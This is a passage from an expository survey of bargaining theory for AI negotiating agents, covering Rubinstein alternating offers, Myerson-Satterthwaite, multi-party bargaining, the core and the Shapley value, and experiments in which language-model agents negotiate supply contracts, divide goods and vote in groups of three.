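A designer who can't settle on a common rule might at least keep other agents from profiting by misstating theirs. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed that an agent should accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. In his example, an agent considers payoffs of 12 each to be fair, and failing to cooperate would give each side 8. The other agent sincerely believes that 11 for the first agent and 13 for itself is fair. Accepting that division would reward others for adopting self-serving ideas of fairness. But the first agent can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other, since both get more than 8 and the other gets less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing to 12 each.

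In his proposal, Yudkowsky assumes that each agent already has a standard of fairness, so the designer still has to choose a bargaining rule. *Cooperative Oracles* later generalised the proposal by giving each player a set of outcomes that it doesn't consider exploitative.

Yudkowsky later suggested a probabilistic version. Suppose two players are dividing $10 in the ultimatum game, and the responder thinks $5 each is fair, perhaps because it is the Shapley value, another rule for sharing joint gains. If the proposer proposes to keep $6, the responder accepts with a probability just below 5/6. The proposer's expected gain is slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so it would have done better to offer an equal split. In general, if the proposer asks for k dollars, where k is more than 5, the responder should accept with a probability just below 5/k.

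The table below compares this suggestion with how people behave in *ultimatum game* experiments. The last column multiplies what the proposer keeps by how often people accept.

| Offer to responder | Acceptance under the rule | Acceptance by people | Proposer's average with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | just under 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | just under 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
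| $2 | just under 63% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | just under 56% | 20% | $1.80 |

People respond to an offer of $4 much as the rule prescribes, but they reject lower offers considerably more often than it prescribes. They also accept $2 far more often when they know the experimenter forbade higher offers, which suggests that they care about discouraging bad offers as well as the amounts.

A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* points out that refusing every offer below $5 would give a calculating proposer just as good a reason to offer $5 as randomising does. Randomising helps only when a low offer arrives anyway, because of a mistake or a sincere disagreement. A responder who randomises then expects about $3.33 from a $4 offer, instead of nothing.

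Another commenter asked why a responder should stop at half. It could accept with a probability equal to the square of the share it receives, which would push a proposer to offer two-thirds. But it would accept that offer only 4/9 of the time and average about $2.96, less than it gets from an equal split. A better-designed greedy rule, such as accepting only $9, would hurt the proposer more. The proposer can defend itself by also randomizing, offering the $9 no more than about 55% of the time so that the greedy responder averages less than $5.

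All of this depends on the proposer knowing the rule and believing that the agent will follow it. Once the proposer has offered $4, refusing gains the agent nothing and costs it $4. A proposer that has already fixed its offer, or that doubts the agent will carry out a refusal, has no reason to offer more. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a first-hand trial of the method at work, in which an employee published the probability of staying for each possible performance rating and then rolled a die. The employee rolled it in private, so the employer had to take the result on trust. An agent would need some way to prove that its refusals were random.

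Agents that sincerely disagree about the fair division lose some of the gains even when both follow the rule honestly. Suppose A considers the Kalai-Smorodinsky division of the computing time fair and proposes 6⅔ hours for itself and 3⅓ for B. B thinks each should get 5, so it accepts with a probability just below 5 ÷ 6⅔, or 3/4. A averages about 5 hours and B about 2.5, and the cluster stands idle a quarter of the time. If B makes the proposal instead, it asks for 5 hours when A thinks B deserves 3⅓, so A accepts only two-thirds of the time. Each then averages about 3⅓ hours, and about a third of the gains are lost.

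The 2013 version can waste less of the gain, because it doesn't require the whole deal to fail. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed that each agent should get the share the other considers fair for it. That gives A 5 hours and B 3⅓, with 1⅔ hours idle. Whichever agent makes the proposal, the responder does better than under random refusal, and the proposer does about as well. This works only if the agents can leave part of the gain unused and resist dividing it up afterwards.

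Another commenter objected that, under Armstrong's scheme, an agent's claims affect only the other agent's payoff, so a spiteful or careless agent could make extreme claims without lowering its own. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by lowering the favoured side's payoff a little more with each step towards an unfair division. Some loss seems unavoidable. According to *ultimatum game*, Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining solution can always be Pareto-optimal and also give other agents no incentive to lie about their payoffs. The agents may still recover part of the loss through changes that benefit both of them whichever rule they would have used.

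Punishing unfair demands hurts an agent most when disagreement is dangerous. Suppose that in a symmetric game of Chicken, a driver who dares gets 5 if the other swerves, the one who swerves gets 1, and a crash gives each −9. An agent that considers 3 each to be fair meets a driver who always dares. If the agent swerves with probability p, the other driver averages 5p − 9(1 − p), which is below 3 only when p is below 6/7. To make daring worse than the fair outcome, the agent therefore has to crash slightly more than one time in seven. It then averages about −0.43, compared with 1 from always swerving. That may be worth it if other drivers are watching and would otherwise learn to dare. The crashes achieve nothing if the other driver sincerely believes that it has the right of way and nobody else will ever hear about the encounter.

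## Bargaining by offers, with private information

The two agents sharing the computing cluster could end up with nothing because each made a single demand and couldn't revise it. Negotiators usually answer a bad offer with an offer of their own. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, showed that this exchange of offers can settle the division without anyone first choosing a rule of fairness. A designer who relies on this result has to make assumptions about how patient the other side is and what it knows.

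### Alternating offers

Two players divide something worth 1. The first proposes a division, and the second either accepts it or refuses and makes its own proposal one round later. They alternate this way, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each player has a discount factor, the fraction of a payoff's value that remains after one round of delay. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 values a share of 0.5 in the next round as much as a share of 0.45 now.

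Any division can be a Nash equilibrium outcome in this game. If the first player plans to hold out forever for a share of 0.8, the second can do no better than take 0.2, and the same argument works for any other share. But the first player would not refuse 0.79 forever. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, therefore use subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach. This rules out threats that a player would rather not carry out.

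Call the discount factors d1 and d2. Let x be the share that the first player keeps whenever it makes the offer, and y the share that the second player keeps whenever it does. If the second player refuses an offer, it will keep y a round later, which is worth d2 × y now. It accepts that much and refuses anything less, so the first player offers exactly that much and keeps

x = 1 − d2 × y.

The same reasoning applies when the second player makes the offer, so y = 1 − d1 × x. Substituting this into the first equation gives

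x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2).

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first player gets 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526. If the second player's factor is 0.8 instead, the first player gets 0.2/0.28, or about 0.714, because waiting hurts the second player more. In both cases, they agree in the first round.

This derivation assumes that a player keeps the same share every time it makes the offer. Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a simple proof that no other equilibrium exists. Suppose both players have a discount factor of 0.9. The first can never get more than 1, so when the second makes the offer, it never has to give away more than 0.9 and keeps at least 0.1. That is worth 0.09 a round earlier, so the second player refuses anything less, and the first can't get more than 0.91. Repeating the argument with 0.91 in place of 1 lowers the limit to 0.837, then to 0.778, and eventually to 0.526. A matching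 argument raises the lower limit on the first player's share from 0 to the same number.

### What the formula takes for granted

The result holds for two players, but with three, many divisions can again be equilibria. The result also requires the two players to know each other's payoffs and patience.

When both discount factors are 0.9, the first player gets a share of 0.526 only if there is no final round. If talks stop after ten rounds, the second player makes the last offer and could take everything, so working backwards gives the first player 0.343. If talks stop after nine rounds, the first player makes the last offer and gets 0.730. The answer is still unique with a final round, but it depends heavily on who would make the last offer.

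The players must also expect rational play after any history. If the first player has demanded 0.6 in every round so far, the second must still expect a demand of 0.526 next time. An agent that learns from its counterpart's behaviour would probably conclude that the counterpart is stubborn, and might give in.

Small changes to the game can bring back many equilibria. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the players take actions that affect each other while they disagree, as an employer and a union might during a dispute. Their model can have many equilibria, including some in which agreement comes late even though neither side has private information.

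### Where the pressure to agree comes from

When rounds are very short and the players are equally patient, the result approaches the Nash division. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed that the right disagreement point for the Nash rule depends on why the players want to settle. In their first model, delay makes an agreement less valuable. In the second, the players don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries a small risk that an outside event will end the talks. The formulas are nearly the same, except that the second replaces the discount factor with the chance that talks survive a round. In the first model, the disagreement point is what the players get while they are still bargaining, whereas in the second it is what they get after talks break down.

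The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues adds the case in which a player can walk out. This option affects the agreement only if it is worth more than the player would get by staying. In the computing example, the Nash rule gave A six hours and B four once A could get two hours elsewhere. That split is correct if an accident might end the talks and leave A with its alternative. If A can leave whenever it likes, the agents should still agree on five hours each, because A has no reason to leave for two. If the alternative were worth six hours, A could credibly threaten to leave, and A would get six hours and B four.

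A designer who puts the principal's best alternative into the Nash rule therefore assumes that breakdown is a real risk. The survey notes that economists commonly do this when they model wage negotiations. If the pressure comes from a strike, the disagreement point should be what each side receives during the strike, not what the workers could earn by quitting.

The "walk out only if it pays" result also depends on when players can leave. It assumes that a player leaves after refusing an offer, so the other side always has one last chance to improve its terms. Shaked considered markets in which traders make quick deals by telephone and can hang up as soon as the other side refuses. A player can then present an offer as final, and the other side believes this in some equilibria but not in others.

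### Patience in software

The economist John Cross remarked in 1969 that if the parties didn't care when they agreed, they wouldn't care whether they agreed. Software doesn't tire of waiting, and two agents can exchange offers every few seconds. If a principal discounts money at 5% a year, one second of delay costs less than two billionths of the deal's value.

A cost that small undermines the uniqueness result. If two players divide a dollar in whole cents and both have a discount factor above 0.99, every division is an equilibrium, because a player would lose more by conceding a cent than by waiting a round. Binmore and colleagues thought that waiting a round usually loses a player more than conceding the smallest unit of money, which was reasonable for people. But on a $10,000 contract priced in cents, one cent is a millionth of the total, which is hundreds of times the cost of a second's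 delay. So impatience alone no longer determines how two fast agents should divide the gains.

The fee for running the model is a more literal cost of delay, but using it in the analysis leads to absurd predictions. When each player pays a fixed amount per round, the player with the lower cost gets everything, or everything minus its own cost for one round. An agent that costs one cent per message would take essentially all of a $10,000 deal from one that costs two cents. If the costs are equal, there are many equilibria, some with delay.

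The risk of breakdown is a more believable source of pressure. A connection may fail, a model may lose track of a long conversation, or a principal may cancel the talks. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, also consider this a more natural reading of the discount factor at machine speed, though they don't test it. If breakdown is the main pressure, the disagreement point is what each principal falls back on afterwards. The two sides then have about equal bargaining power, even if one principal is much more patient than the other.

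Liang and Xu distinguish two kinds of patience that are the same in Rubinstein's model. Economic patience is how little the principal actually loses from delay, and strategic patience is the discount factor that the principal writes into the agent's prompt. In Rubinstein's formula, a higher discount factor always brings a larger share. If a principal's true discount factor is 0.8 and the other side's is 0.9, its agent gets a share of 0.357 when it makes the first offer. Instructing the agent to act as if its discount factor were 0.9 would raise that share to 0.526 if the other side believed it, but the other principal can give its agent a false discount factor too.

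### When neither side knows what the other would accept

Suppose a seller has one item to sell. Only the seller knows its cost, meaning the lowest price it would accept, and only the buyer knows how much it values the item. The two numbers are independent, each can fall anywhere in some range, and the ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worth making. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if either side can decline to take part and no outsider subsidises the deal, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which they trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem applies to alternating offers, and more intelligent agents can't escape it, because it already assumes that both sides are perfectly rational.

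Suppose, for example, that the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent and each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile trade took place, the gains would average 1/6 per encounter, counting encounters without a trade as 0.

A buyer can pretend that its value is slightly lower than it is, so it will report its value honestly only if its expected profit rises with that value at a rate equal to its chance of trading. If every worthwhile trade takes place, a buyer with value v trades with probability v, so its expected profit must be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 across all buyers. By the same argument, sellers need an average of 1/6. Buyers and sellers together therefore need 1/3, which is twice the average gain from their trades.

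Under the best procedure, the buyer and seller trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. Each side then needs an average profit of only 9/128, and the trades produce an average gain of 9/64, exactly enough for both. The players miss 7 of every 16 worthwhile trades but still get 84% of the available gains, because the missed trades are the least valuable.

In a sealed-bid double auction, the buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, which Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson described in 1983, the buyer bids two-thirds of its value plus 1/12 and the seller asks two-thirds of its cost plus 1/4. With a value of 0.9 and a cost of 0.3, the bid is 0.683, the ask is 0.45, and they trade at about 0.567. With a value of 0.6 and a cost of 0.4, the bid is 0.483 and the ask is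 0.517, so they don't trade, even though the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by 0.2.

The same auction has other equilibria. In one, both players treat 1/2 as the going price. Each names 1/2 if trading at that price would be profitable for them, and otherwise names a price that prevents a trade. The gains then average 1/8. In another, the buyer always bids 0, the seller always asks 1, and they never trade. Separately built agents could also follow different conventions. A buyer that treats 0.4 as the going price will never trade with a seller that treats 0.6 as the going price, even if the item is worth 1 to the buyer and costs the seller nothing. So even with the best available protocol, the designer still has to choose an equilibrium.

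### Language models bargaining over supply contracts

Liang and Xu compared how language-model agents bargain under private information with an equilibrium. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether it can expect to sell about 80 units or about 40, and the seller considers both equally likely. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and may add a message in ordinary language. If they haven't agreed after ten rounds, both get nothing. The prompts give the payoff formulas and both sides' discount factors, but don't suggest a strategy.

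The study covers 9,840 negotiations. In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained 240 times against a copy of itself. A deal is worth making whether the buyer's demand is high or low, so the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, and very little of the gain from trade is lost in equilibrium. If the buyer goes first, the two sides reach a deal at once. If the seller goes first, a high-demand buyer accepts the opening offer, while a low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts.

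| | Rounds | Share of possible gains | Share after discounting | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |
| Flagship models | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

The last column gives the share of negotiations that ended in a contract on which at least one side expected to lose money, although the prompts told the agents to refuse such contracts. Two older models that don't reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, account for nearly all of these contracts. The third baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, does reason before answering and had a rate of 2.9%.

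Liang and Xu conclude that capability governs how much value the agents create, but this holds only before discounting. After discounting, the flagship models did no better than the baseline ones, because they found better contracts but took longer to reach them. Whether the discounted or undiscounted value is the better measure depends on whether the discount factor in the prompt represents a real loss from delay. If a round takes a few seconds, the better contracts were probably worth the extra rounds.

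The extra rounds seem to come partly from weak opening offers by sellers. In equilibrium, the seller's first offer separates the two kinds of buyer, but the models that opened as sellers proposed 60.5 units on average, which is about halfway between the two levels of demand and suits neither. Buyers came closer to the theory. When they moved first, high-demand buyers proposed about 78 units and low-demand buyers about 42. High-demand buyers sometimes pretended to have low demand, as the theory predicts, but they did so least when impatient, the opposite of what it predicts.

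The models also divided the gains more evenly than the equilibrium does. With a discount factor of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, the equilibrium gives the buyer about 13% of the gains, and the models gave it 40%. With the discount factors reversed, the equilibrium gives the buyer about 91%, and the models gave it 71%. Patience affected the division more than anything else that varied in the main experiment, but explained only about 14% of the variation between deals.

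When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's, although nothing in the theory makes the division depend on which company trained the models. One flagship, Qwen3-Max, gave the buyer 91%. It also kept only 27% when selling to other companies' flagships. The study doesn't identify the cause, and Liang and Xu expect the exact shares to change as companies update their models.

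Liang and Xu also tested patience as a setting the principal can choose. When a principal's real discount factor was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers if the prompt gave the true number. As buyers, five of the nine earned more when the prompt made them less patient than their principals, which contradicts the rule that more patience is always better. The size of that advantage is uncertain because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results. They also held the other side's setting fixed and told each agent the other's discount factor. A real counterpart would have to guess that number, and its principal could adjust its own agent in response.

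### Checking the messages

A designer can also change the rules under which agents exchange offers. Two widely used standards are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent find another and delegate work to it. Both specify how messages travel, but neither requires the resulting deals to be efficient or fair. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes adding bargaining rules to A2A as message formats. For alternating offers, each message has to be an offer, an acceptance or an exit, the turn numbers have to run in order, and nobody can move the deadline. A program between the agents checks each message and sends back any that break a rule.

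This format happens to solve Shaked's problem with exits. An agent exits instead of accepting an offer, so the other side has always had a last chance to improve its terms. An agent can still write "final offer" in a message, but the format gives the other side a reason to doubt it.

In the main test, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued A at 2 a unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. The best division gives each agent all of the good it prefers, for a total value of 400. Splitting both goods equally yields 300, or 75% of the maximum. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials of each condition with two of Meta's small open models, each paired with a copy of itself. The table shows the average share of the maximum in trials that ended in a deal, with the standard deviation in brackets.

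| | Free conversation | Required format | Format with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% (10.2) | 75.8% (15.2) | 78.2% (8.3) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% (9.3) | 83.5% (6.6) | 82.8% (5.8) |

The required format clearly helped the larger model. Checking the messages didn't raise the average by more than chance could explain, but it made the results less variable, especially for the smaller model. Every trial with the format ended in a deal. Almost all the free conversations did too, counting the agreements that Albayaydh and Zhao found in the transcripts after their software had missed them. Even with checking, the smaller model did little better than an equal split.

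They also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is always a best strategy under this rule. The bidders' values were 40, 65 and 90. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials when it held the highest value, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. Albayaydh and Zhao regard this as their most striking result, because the same rules produced honest bids from one model and not from the other. However, any bid above 65 won the item at the same price, so the smaller model may only have been careless. But against a rival bid of 85, a bid of 75 would have lost the item, and against a rival bid of 95, a bid of 100 would have won it at a loss.

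This is weak evidence for a general claim about protocols. Both models are small and come from the same company, and groups of three agents completed a third task in only 1 of 24 attempts. The study did not pair different models, though A2A is meant for that case.

### A cleverer agent or a better protocol

The idea of designing the rules instead of the negotiator goes back to *Rules of Encounter* (1994), by Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin. They proposed that the designers of negotiating machines agree in advance on a protocol under which each designer would want to deploy a simple agent that follows it. The right protocol depends on what the agents negotiate about, so Rosenschein and Zlotkin distinguished domains in which agents redistribute tasks from those in which they try to bring about a particular state of the world, fully or in part.

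A designer can address some failures with either a stronger model or a short program. The flagship models never signed a loss-making contract with a copy of themselves. A principal with a weaker model could get most of that protection from a program that compares the payment with the cost or the expected revenue, and Liang and Xu recommend such a check. The program has to run on the principal's own side, because a checker between the agents has access only to their messages, not to the terms each side would accept.

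The two remedies differ more in who benefits. When GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, it kept about 48% of the gains. Its principal could switch to GPT-5.2 alone and would then keep about 62%, but nearly all of the increase would come out of the buyer's share, since mixing the two models made no clear difference to the total. A better protocol can raise the total for both sides, but both have to adopt it. A stricter protocol isn't always better. When Liang and Xu removed the ordinary-language messages and left only numerical offers, the agents captured 92.8% of the possible gains instead of 95.4%.

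A protocol also affects who gets what, so the principals may disagree about which one to use. In 1984 Hervé Moulin designed a protocol that leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky division. Each agent bids a probability, and the higher bidder makes the first proposal. If the other agent refuses, it makes a counter-offer. If the first agent accepts the counter-offer, it takes effect only with the probability the first agent bid, and otherwise both get nothing. In the computing example, both bid 2/3. If A proposes, B could refuse and ask for five hours, which would be worth 3⅓ hours on average, so A offers B 3⅓ and keeps 6⅔. Equally patient agents making rapid alternating offers would settle on about five hours each, so B's principal would have good reason to reject Moulin's protocol.

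## Bargaining among three or more parties

When two patient agents alternate offers, there is only one equilibrium division, so bargaining can determine the division without a fairness rule. The equilibrium division is no longer unique when a third agent must also consent. Suppose A, B and C are dividing something worth 1. A proposes a division, B accepts or refuses it, and then C does. If either refuses, B proposes in the next round, followed by C and then A again if refusals continue. All three have the same discount factor, d.

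### Any division can be an equilibrium

Avner Shaked found that if d is at least 1/2, every division of the total of 1 is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium. He never published the result, but Sutton reported it in 1986, and Herrero had proved a version of it in a 1985 thesis.

Binmore and colleagues describe strategies that support a lopsided division, such as one that gives A 0.1, B 0.1 and C 0.8 when d is 0.9. The players keep track of a target division, which starts as this one. Each proposes the target and accepts any offer worth at least d times its own share of the target. If a proposer asks for more than its target share, the target changes before anyone responds. The new target gives everything to one of the other two players, one to whom the proposer offered less than 1/2.

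Suppose A asks for 0.4 and offers 0.3 each to B and C. The new target gives B everything. B refuses, because getting 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now. B then proposes to take everything, and the others accept because refusing would only bring the same proposal again. A ends up with nothing instead of 0.1. A could instead offer B 0.6, keep 0.3 and leave 0.1 for C, but then C becomes the favoured player and refuses. If A keeps anything, at least one of B and C gets less than 1/2 and can be rewarded for refusing.

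The two-player proof fails here because it relies on an offer of 0.9 always being enough to win over a single opponent. With two opponents, A would have to offer 0.9 to each, or 1.8 in total.

Okbay (2012) points out in *One–Memory in Multiperson Bargaining* that a four-state machine can carry out these strategies, so restricting agents to simple programs doesn't remove the extra equilibria.

The problem gets worse if the responders vote at the same time. A responder that expects the other to refuse loses nothing by refusing too, since its vote makes no difference. Haller used this in 1986 to extend the result to any discount factor. Carvalho (2015), in *Multiplayer Bargaining with Delayed Agreement*, proves that the players can also agree in any later round or never agree. In the equilibrium without agreement, each proposer demands everything and each responder refuses any offer of less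 than everything. A platform that collects votes one at a time prevents this deadlock because the last voter knows when its vote is decisive, but Shaked's strategies still work.

### Two ways back to a single answer

Herrero also showed that there is only one equilibrium if the players' strategies are stationary, meaning that they ignore everything that happened in earlier rounds. Let x be the share that a proposer keeps. The next player in line would be the proposer after a refusal, so it accepts dx now. The last player would by then be next in line, so it accepts d²x. The shares add up to 1, so

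x + dx + d²x = 1.

When d is 0.9, the proposer gets 0.369, the next player 0.332 and the last 0.299. As d approaches 1, each share approaches a third, which is also the Nash division for three players in this position.

Stationary behaviour follows from the equilibrium in the two-player game, but a designer has to assume it when there are three players. Binmore and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify because it also requires the players' beliefs about one another to ignore the past. Language-model agents are unlikely to satisfy it, since they usually receive the whole conversation as input and can respond to a demand from ten rounds ago. Okbay proves that the division is the same under the weaker assumption that players respond only to the current offer and the previous round. A platform could delete older messages to encourage this behaviour, but it couldn't stop agents from keeping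 their own notes.

Even when players use stationary strategies, their expected payoffs may not be unique if the sum a group can divide depends on who belongs to it. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (Evdokimov, 2026) analyzes a model in which a randomly chosen player proposes a group and a division, and only the members of that group vote. In this model, expected payoffs are unique if any group above a certain size can divide the same fixed sum. In one example where they are not, a player lowers the total of any group it joins. If that player often passes when its turn comes to propose, the others can expect more from waiting, so the player would have to offer them more to join its group and has even more reason to pass.

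The other way to get a single answer is to change the rules. Krishna and Serrano (1996), in *Multilateral Bargaining*, let a player who is satisfied with its share take it and leave while the rest continue. Suppose A offers B and C a share of y each, and B accepts and leaves. If C refuses, C and A bargain over the remaining 1 − y, and C makes the next offer. The two-player formula gives C a fraction 1/(1 + d) of what remains, one round later. To get C's agreement now, A therefore has to offer

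y = d(1 − y)/(1 + d), or y = d/(1 + 2d).

When the discount factor d is 0.9, A keeps 0.357 and B and C get 0.321 each. Shaked's strategies fail here because nobody can promise C everything once B has left with a share.

Suh and Wen (2003), in *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution*, also get a unique equilibrium by splitting the talks into a series of two-player sessions, with one player leaving after each. However, Baliga and Serrano (2001) show in *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals* that there are several equilibria again when players can leave early but learn only their own shares.

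A designer can't make unfamiliar agents ignore the past. A right to leave with one's share is more dependable, because it is part of the protocol and every participant can check that it applies. But it requires someone to pay out a share before the others have agreed. A firm can take its part of a cash settlement and leave, but it can't take a third of the benefit of a common data format before the other two firms adopt it.

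### When two can leave out the third

So far, every player has had a veto. Now suppose A, B and C divide a dollar by majority vote, so any two can decide the split. If they start from equal shares, A and B can agree to take 50 cents each. C can then offer A 60 cents and keep 40. B, now left with nothing, can offer C 50 cents and keep 50, which leaves A with nothing and looking for a partner.

The core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on for all its members by acting alone. In this game it is empty. Any pair can take the whole dollar, so a division in the core would have to give every pair at least a dollar in total. Adding up the three pairs counts each player twice, so the three shares would have to total at least $1.50, more than the dollar available.

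John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed a different test in 1944, which applies to a set of divisions instead of a single one. One division overturns another if some group can enforce it and every member of that group prefers it. A set is stable if no division in it overturns another in it, and every division outside it is overturned by one inside. One stable set consists of the three divisions in which two players get 50 cents each and the third gets nothing. In another, C always gets 10 cents and A and B divide the other 90 in any way. Any fixed amount below 50 cents would work in place of C's 10, and A or B could take C's place, so there are infinitely many stable sets. A stable set is best understood as a convention about which deals are acceptable, and agents that follow different conventions can each regard the other's proposal as unacceptable.

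A fixed order of proposals can remove the cycling, but it may produce an extreme result. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) gives an example in which three people divide a dollar in at most three rounds, and the first proposer takes all of it in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose A, B and C propose in that order. In the third round, C could take everything, since the others would get nothing without a deal. In the second round, A therefore expects nothing from waiting and will vote for B to take everything. In the first round, C expects nothing from waiting and will vote for A to take everything. Even in such a small game, it is hard to tell which player is weak, because C would have all the power in the last round but votes for A in the first and gets nothing.

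Majority voting also changes the value of having an alternative. In the two-player examples, an agent usually benefited from a better fallback, or at least lost nothing. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) study bargaining that may break down after a failed vote, leaving each player with a known fallback payoff. In their stationary equilibria, a better fallback always raises a player's expected payoff under unanimity, but can lower it under any weaker voting rule. A player with a good fallback must be offered more, so proposers look for partners who will accept less. Experiments with groups of three people supported several, but not all, of their predictions. An agent that advertises its principal's strong alternative may therefore help the principal under unanimity but harm it under majority rule.

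### The glove game

The core can also consist of a single division that seems too extreme. Suppose A owns a left glove, B and C each own a right glove, and a pair is worth 1. If A gets 0.9 and B gets 0.1, C can offer A 0.95 for the left glove and keep 0.05. B can then outbid C, and this can continue as long as A gets less than 1, so the only division in the core gives A everything.

The Shapley value divides the same total of 1 differently. *Shapley-Coop* (2025), which uses it to reward self-interested language-model agents, explains it as a player's average contribution when the players arrive in a random order. A completes a pair unless A arrives first, so A does this in four of the six possible orders. B completes a pair only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B. The Shapley value is therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

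*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) restates the classic result that only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity. Additivity means that a player's share of two games combined is the sum of its shares in each. Efficiency here must require both that the shares add up to the total and that a player who never adds anything gets nothing. Otherwise, an equal split would also satisfy all three conditions.

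| | Question | Majority division | Glove game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Which divisions can no group improve on by itself? | none | 1, 0, 0 |
| Stable set | Which sets of divisions could serve as a convention? | infinitely many sets | infinitely many sets |
| Shapley value | What does each player add on average? | 1/3 each | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

The core assumes that any group can meet and make a binding deal, and that B and C will keep undercutting each other. But B and C might form a cartel. One stable set of the glove game contains every division in which they get equal shares, whatever A gets. The Shapley value assumes that everyone takes part and gives each player what its contribution deserves. It doesn't predict that the players will accept the result. A and C receive 5/6 between them under the Shapley value, but could leave B out and share the whole 1. A designer who divides the gains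 by Shapley value needs some other reason for the agents to stay.

Binmore and colleagues describe four bargaining procedures for one seller and two buyers. This setting amounts to the glove game when both buyers value the item at 1. The results below are for short delays between rounds.

| Procedure | What A gets |
|---|---|
| A announces a price to both buyers, who can reply with offers of their own | 1 |
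| A telephones one buyer, and can switch to the other only when it is A's turn to make an offer | about 1/2 |
| Each round pairs A with a random buyer | about 1 |
| Random pairs meet, and either player can offer to rent the other's property rights | about 2/3 on average |

The telephone result holds when one buyer values the item slightly more than the other. The last result assumes stationary strategies. In the random pairings, a buyer who refuses an offer may lose the item to a rival in the next round, so it accepts a price close to 1. On the telephone, a buyer can refuse and make a counter-offer before A can hang up. A gains little by calling the second buyer, who could do the same. The core and the Shapley value each match the outcomes of some of these procedures, but neither matches the telephone outcome.

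### Language models in groups of three

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested how a language model handles other agents' vetoes. Three copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B represented different groups. One requested a plan, another chose which plan to put to a vote, and all three voted. Unless the vote was unanimous, each group got its fallback payoff. These were the payoffs in one game:

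| Plan | Proposer | Requester | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Proposer's favourite | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer offered its favourite option, the requester voted against it, and everyone got the fallback. If each agent had voted in its own interest, the other compromise would have passed and given the proposer 57.

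Over 60 games, the groups reached an agreement that benefited everyone only 6 times. When the proposer saw how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31. Ali reports an increase of 41.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 18.8 to 58.5. The comparison was careful because both versions of the proposer saw the same payoffs and the same reminder that three yes votes were necessary. Still, two of the four plans benefited everyone, so the help only brought the model up to about the 50% rate at which a proposer choosing at random would have offered one of them.

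The failure was in the choice of which offers to put to the vote, and the voters made no comparable mistakes. Across both conditions, they approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and the requester rejected all 83 that would have lost its group points. In all 60 games, the requester had asked for a plan that benefited everyone.

An earlier experiment used GPT-4.1 to compare majority rule with unanimity in 12 games of conflicting interests, each played under two message conditions. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and every one left some group worse off than its fallback. Under unanimity, only two offers passed, both of which benefited everyone, so the rule protected the minority mostly by preventing agreement.

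In these experiments, the payoffs were public, the menu was fixed, and copies of one model played all three roles. Ali did not test the counts under majority rule or with private information. A proposer could also have used the counts by picking any plan marked "3", without thinking about votes.

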